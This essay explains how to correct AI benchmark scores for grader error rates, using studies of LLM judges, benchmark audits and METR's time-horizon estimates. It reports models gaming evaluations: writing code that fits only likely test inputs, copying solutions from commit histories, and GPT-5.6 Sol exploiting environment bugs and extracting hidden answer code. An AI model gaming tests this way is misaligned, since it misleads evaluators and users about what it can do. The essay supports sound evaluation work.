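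Underestimating a dangerous capability is more worrying than overestimating it, and a series of failures can look more reassuring than it should. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, two versions of Gemini 1.0 failed all ten runs at each of four steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used those 40 failures to calculate how many attempts a model could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, counting each try at one step as an attempt.

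- If every failure sends the model back to the start, the answer is 185 attempts.
- If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the answer is only 10.

Both figures depend on the assumption that the model is no more likely to pass a step in real use than from the prepared position, whatever has happened earlier in the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that the test can't show whether this is true, and they cite the underestimates that Højmark and colleagues found as a reason to doubt it.

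## When error rates are unknown or change from model to model

All the corrections so far need values for φ and α. Often nobody has measured these rates, or the only measurements come from another model's work. The rates can vary a lot. The ScopeBench judge had a false-positive rate of 35% on one set of runs and about 9.5% on another.

### One score and three unknowns

A raw score gives one equation, p = φθ + α(1 − θ), with three unknowns. If a detector passes 30% of attempts in the long run, all of these combinations fit perfectly:

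| True capability θ | Sensitivity φ | False-positive rate α |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any value | 30% |
| 13.3% | 95% | 20% |
| 23.5% | 95% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% |
| 100% | 30% | Any value |

Every row gives the observed count the same probability, so maximum likelihood can't distinguish between them, and a Bayesian calculation leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior. A test with 4,000 tasks would measure the 30% figure more precisely, but all six rows would still fit equally well. Statisticians call θ non-identifiable here because no amount of this kind of data can determine it.

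Partial knowledge of the error rates still gives bounds. If the detector never passes a failure, θ is at least 30%, because the only possible errors are missed successes. If it never misses a success, θ is at most 30%. More generally, the corrected score (p − α)/(φ − α) falls when either φ or α rises. Suppose an evaluator is confident only that φ is between 85% and 100% and that α is between 5% and 20%. The highest values of both rates give the lower bound, and the lowest values give the upper bound:

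(0.30 − 0.20) / (1.00 − 0.20) = 12.5%

(0.30 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 31.3%

The margin of error from having only 40 tasks comes on top of this range.

Raw scores also bound the error rates. If φ is larger than α, the long-run score can't be below α or above φ. If the same detector gives a weak model a long-run score of 4%, then α is at most 4%, and the model that scored 30% must have a capability of at least (0.30 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or about 27%. This argument works only if α is the same for both models.

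### Asking the same judge again

Several independent verdicts on each attempt can supply the missing equations. Suppose that three detectors with identical error rates grade every attempt and make their mistakes independently. Each detector's raw score will be 30% if θ is 23.5%, φ is 95% and α is 10%, but also if θ is 60%, φ is 50% and α is 0%. All three detectors will pass about 20% of the attempts in the first case and 7.5% in the second. The proportions of attempts with zero, one, two and three passes are enough to work out all three unknowns, provided that φ is larger than α. This condition is needed because a second solution, with successes and failures swapped, would otherwise fit equally well.

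The easiest way to get three verdicts is to run one judge three times, but those verdicts aren't independent. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the judge's text generation, but each run grades the same answer. If a wrong answer contains a mistake that the judge tends to overlook, the judge will probably overlook it again.

Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this effect with 52,500 verdicts from seven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, rating each answer ten times under each of three prompts. Human labels served as the ground truth.

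If two verdicts on the same answer have correlation ρ, then N verdicts are worth

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. On the half of the study that used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The formula also has a ceiling of 1/ρ. With the main prompt, the judge Qwen3-32B had a ρ of 0.72. Ten of its verdicts were worth 1.34 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.39. Larger judges weren't noticeably less correlated than smaller ones, although the study included no judge from the frontier.

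The usual statistical model for repeated verdicts assumes that they are independent. When a judge gives the same verdict ten times out of ten, the model therefore gives it a very low estimated error rate, whether or not the verdict is correct. Zhang and Martinez fitted this model in 42 settings (seven judges, three prompts and two sets of questions). Its 95% intervals for α never contained the value from the human labels, and it underestimated the total error rate, (1 − φ) + α, every time, by a median of 31 percentage points.

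Adding ρ to the model as a fourth unknown raises the number of verdicts needed per answer from three to five. On the balanced questions, about 90% of the new model's 95% intervals for α contained the true value, but the intervals were 53 points wide on average. In simulations with ten verdicts and a true total error rate of 25%, the new model still underestimated that rate by 10 points when ρ was 0.75 and by 19 points when ρ was 0.90. Many of the real judges had correlations in this range.

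It is also impossible to tell from the unlabelled data whether a judge is better than chance. In seven of the 42 settings, all with hard questions and no reference answer, the judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. In those settings, labelling a tenth of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated success rate from 27 points to 4. A random sample would probably help less, because Zhang and Martinez chose their labelled answers to have nearly the same proportion of successes as the full set.

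### A newer model that exploits weak tests

Suppose an evaluator calibrated the running detector on an older model and found φ = 0.95 and α = 0.10. A newer model now gets 12 passes in 40, and the old rates give it a corrected score of 23.5%. But the newer model exploits weak tests, for instance by writing code that handles only the inputs the tests are likely to try. The detector therefore passes 20% of its failures instead of 10%, and the corrected score should be

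(0.30 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.10/0.75 = 13.3%.

That corresponds to about 5.3 true successes and 34.7 failures. The detector passes about 5.1 of the successes and 6.9 of the failures, so more than half of the 12 passes are probably false. Using the old rates, the evaluator would have estimated that about a quarter of the passes were false.

The 95% interval for the 40 tasks, from 7% to 42%, includes 13.3% only because the test is so small. With 4,000 tasks and the same 200 labels, the corrected score would still be about 10 points too high, but its standard error would be only 2.9 points, so the interval would probably exclude the true value.

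Reusing old error rates is even riskier when comparing models. Suppose the older model's true capability is 23.5% and the newer model's is 20%. If α is 0.20 for the newer model, its raw score averages 35%, and correcting that score with the old rates gives 29.4%. The evaluator would report an improvement of about six points when capability had fallen by 3.5.

### Error rates depend on the model as well as the judge

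The Rogan–Gladen estimator allows the success rate to differ between the calibration and test sets, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets.

φ and α are averages over the correct and incorrect answers that a particular model writes, so they can change from model to model even when the judge and its prompt stay the same. Suppose a judge passes 2% of blatant mistakes and 50% of subtle ones. If 10% of a model's failures are subtle, α is 6.8%. If 60% are subtle, α is 30.8%.

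Fiedler tested what happens when evaluators use the same calibration for different models. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, and two larger models judged their reasoning without seeing the final answers. Fiedler measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores, as an evaluator might without the budget to label a new model's answers.

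On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. In the raw scores, Gemma was 12.7 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge and 11.5 points behind with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. The correction increased these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and neither 95% interval included zero.

Mistral Large's error rates show what went wrong:

| Model | True accuracy | Raw score | Sensitivity φ | False-positive rate α | Score corrected with Qwen's rates |
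|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.6% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 65.2% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8% | 82.6% | 98.8% | 60.5% | 58% |

The judge accepted almost all of Qwen's correct answers but only three-quarters of Gemma's. Qwen's rates imply that the judge very rarely rejects a correct answer, so the correction based on them attributed Gemma's lower raw score to many more failures.

Fiedler derives a formula for the resulting bias. If Δφ and Δα are the new model's error rates minus the ones used in the correction, the corrected score is wrong by about

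[θΔφ + (1 − θ)Δα] / (φ − α),

where φ and α in the denominator are the rates used in the correction. For the model that exploits weak tests, this is 0.867 × 0.10/0.85, or 10.2 points, which is the difference between 23.5% and 13.3%. Qwen's φ − α is only 0.38, so dividing by it makes the effect of any mismatch 2.6 times as large.

Separate calibrations for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen estimator still performed poorly. With Mistral Large as the judge, its 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, calibrated on both models' answers, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 or 15 points instead of the actual 4.8.

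Measuring φ − α for each model gives some warning that a shared calibration may mislead. In biology, φ − α was clearly lower for Gemma than for Qwen under both judges. In maths, the difference was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind Qwen, with intervals that excluded zero. The true gap between the two models was less than half a point. So similar values of φ − α don't prove that sharing a calibration is safe.

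Fiedler's findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, because Fiedler tested cases where the assumption behind the correction fails. We don't know how often it fails in practice. Fiedler used only two small models and a hard judging task, and some of the judges' apparent misses may be correct answers reached through poor reasoning. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that error rates carry over from one model to another. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring and correcting for error rates separately in recognisable groups, such as short and long responses. That would help if the models differ mainly in how many answers fall into each group, but not if error rates also differ between models within a group.

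### What benchmark audits measure

An audit of a benchmark usually reports the share of its tasks that are broken. This share differs from 1 − φ and α because those are rates over attempts, and a broken task may give the wrong result for all, some or none of the attempts at it.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that software engineers audited the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which OpenAI describes as a minimum. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test suite imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features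 that the description didn't ask for. Another 5.1% had other problems.

These flaws mainly lower φ, but the audit doesn't give its value. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. Assuming correct solutions are equally common on all 500 tasks and the other tests reject none of them, φ would be 83.6% if the flawed tests rejected every correct solution and 91.8% if they rejected half.

The rate also depends on the model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that has seen a project's later code has a higher φ because it can pass tests that would reject an equally good programmer who hasn't seen that code.

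The audit also leaves α unknown, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed. Models tend to pass tasks with weak tests, so few such tasks would have entered the sample. The maintainers in the first section did review passes, but they also judged code quality, so combining the two studies wouldn't give a consistent pair of error rates.

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, found errors in both directions, and estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200 of these as broken, while human engineers counted 249. The other 445 tasks got no closer review. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may be better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too weak.

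The best model had passed 80.3% of these tasks, or about 587. Only 531 tasks are outside the agents' list of broken ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 tasks on the list. By the human engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some of these passes may be correct solutions that happened to satisfy strict tests, and others may be incomplete work that passed weak ones. Adding 30% to a score or subtracting 30% from it therefore would not correct it.

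Models can get false passes even on good tests by copying solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Better tests would not have caught this, since the copied code works. If copying doesn't count as solving the task, α is higher for models that copy more.

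FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and its detector compares a model's answer with a stored one. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the research group Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, together 42% of the original 350. Such errors probably lower φ most of the time, because a correct answer won't match a wrong stored answer, and a wrong answer passes only if it matches the stored one, for instance because the model repeats the problem author's mistake. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the new version shows a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities, which fits this explanation. But the 42% doesn't measure how often the detector rejected correct answers, and part of the increase could come from removing problems.

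Earlier corrections to the benchmark show how the same fault can affect models differently. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a grading fault that had rejected correct answers by GPT-5 Pro and four settings of GPT-5.2 to one problem. The fault didn't affect the scores of models that couldn't solve the problem. The hardest tier has 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

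Network failures can also lower φ for one model but not another. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on those 48 problems, eight attempts ran into connection errors, and the scoring procedure generally counted such attempts as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. Without the errors, it would have scored between 2% and 19%, depending on how many of the eight it solved.

When the tasks are faulty, repairing them and grading the models again is better than applying a statistical correction. Epoch AI did this for the grading fault and could reuse the models' stored answers. Another problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI had to run the models again.

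### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Relabelling can determine φ and α only once evaluators agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same kind of setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

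METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | What success means | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | Completing the task within the rules | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | Completing the task within the rules, among attempts without detected cheating | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Passing by any means | Over 270 hours | Not given |

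The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The horizon is the task length at which a fitted success curve crosses 50%, so results on the longest tasks affect it strongly. The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why that interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

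GPT-5.6 Sol's rank depends on how cheating is scored. METR had earlier estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Sol's horizon is below that if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success.

Some of the uncertainty is about detection. If METR missed some cheating, those attempts count as successes in all three calculations, which makes the first two estimates too high. More careful review could reduce this error, but the three figures would differ even if METR had identified every case correctly, because they measure different things.

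A base rate doesn't resolve this either. Suppose a model passes 12 of 40 tasks with an otherwise perfect detector, and 6 of the passes involved cheating. The smooth prior from earlier, Beta(1.3, 8.7), gives these posterior expectations:

| Treatment of the six cheating attempts | Observed rate | Posterior expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 6/40 = 15.0% | 14.6% |
| Leave out | 6/34 = 17.6% | 16.6% |
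| Count as successes | 12/40 = 30.0% | 26.6% |

The prior pulls all three figures towards 13% but doesn't indicate which one to use. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, the posterior expectations would be almost exactly 15%, 17.6% and 30%.

The prior also needs a definition of success. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so earlier results from that method provide a base rate for the 11.3-hour figure, but not for how often a model passes by any means, including cheating. If an evaluator picks whichever figure lies closest to the past trend, the test can hardly ever show a departure from it.

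METR did use the trend, along with other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a reasonable use of outside evidence, as long as readers know that the conclusion doesn't come from the time-horizon test. That evidence would be weaker if capability had just jumped, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did.

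The right definition depends on the decision. A company that wants reliable work from a model should count cheating as failure, because it can't use the result. Someone worried about what a model could do if it tried needs to know whether it could have solved the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure assumes that it could have solved none of them, and counting every one as a success assumes that it could have solved them all. So if METR's detection was accurate, the horizon for honest work lies somewhere between 11.3 hours and the figure above 270. Someone worried about security breaches may want to count skill at finding exploits as part of the model's capability.

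More data can narrow the range for honest work if evaluators close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the affected tasks again. METR thinks prompts and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might help even where a loophole remains.

### Signs that the error rates are wrong

An impossible estimate is the easiest sign that the error rates have changed. A corrected score slightly below zero can occur by chance in a small test. But suppose a detector passed 10 of 100 labelled failures in calibration, giving a measured α of 10%, and then passes only 2% of 4,000 test attempts. The corrected score is −9.4%. As long as φ is larger than α, the true false-positive rate on this test can't be much above 2%, and at that rate 10 false passes in 100 would be extremely unlikely. The calibration failures must have been different from the failures in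 the test. The evaluator should label a sample of attempts from the test itself rather than just cut the estimate off at zero. With only 80 passes, labelling all of them is practical, along with a random sample of the fails.

A gap between two detectors' corrected estimates is another warning sign. In the example with weak tests, correcting the test suite's pass rate with the old error rates gives 23.5%. A code reviewer with φ = 0.90 and α = 0.05, who isn't fooled by the exploits, would pass about 16% of the attempts, which corrects to 13.3%. If the gap is too large for the margins of error to explain, at least one pair of error rates is wrong. The evaluator can then label a random sample of the attempts on which the detectors disagree to find out which one is wrong.

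Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence, because they can make the same mistakes. In Fiedler's biology test, both judges ranked the wrong model higher. A judge can also get the difference between two models right by luck. On law questions, the raw scores from Mistral Large, acting as judge, put Gemma 2.5 points ahead of Qwen, close to the true difference of 2.6, even though it overestimated both models' accuracy by about 39 points.

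The most direct check is to label some of each new model's attempts and compare the detector's error rates on them with the old rates. Small samples can miss important changes, since an evaluator needs about 200 labelled failures from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in α from 10% to 20%. If the rates have changed, the evaluator should correct the new model's score using only the new labels, with PPI++ if they come from a random sample of that model's attempts.

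A small φ − α is a reason for caution even when the rates seem stable. Fiedler recommends publishing φ, α and their margins of error for each model, and making a weaker claim when these figures look bad instead of choosing the estimator that gives the most favourable result. An evaluator who can't afford new labels can still report the range of θ consistent with plausible error rates.
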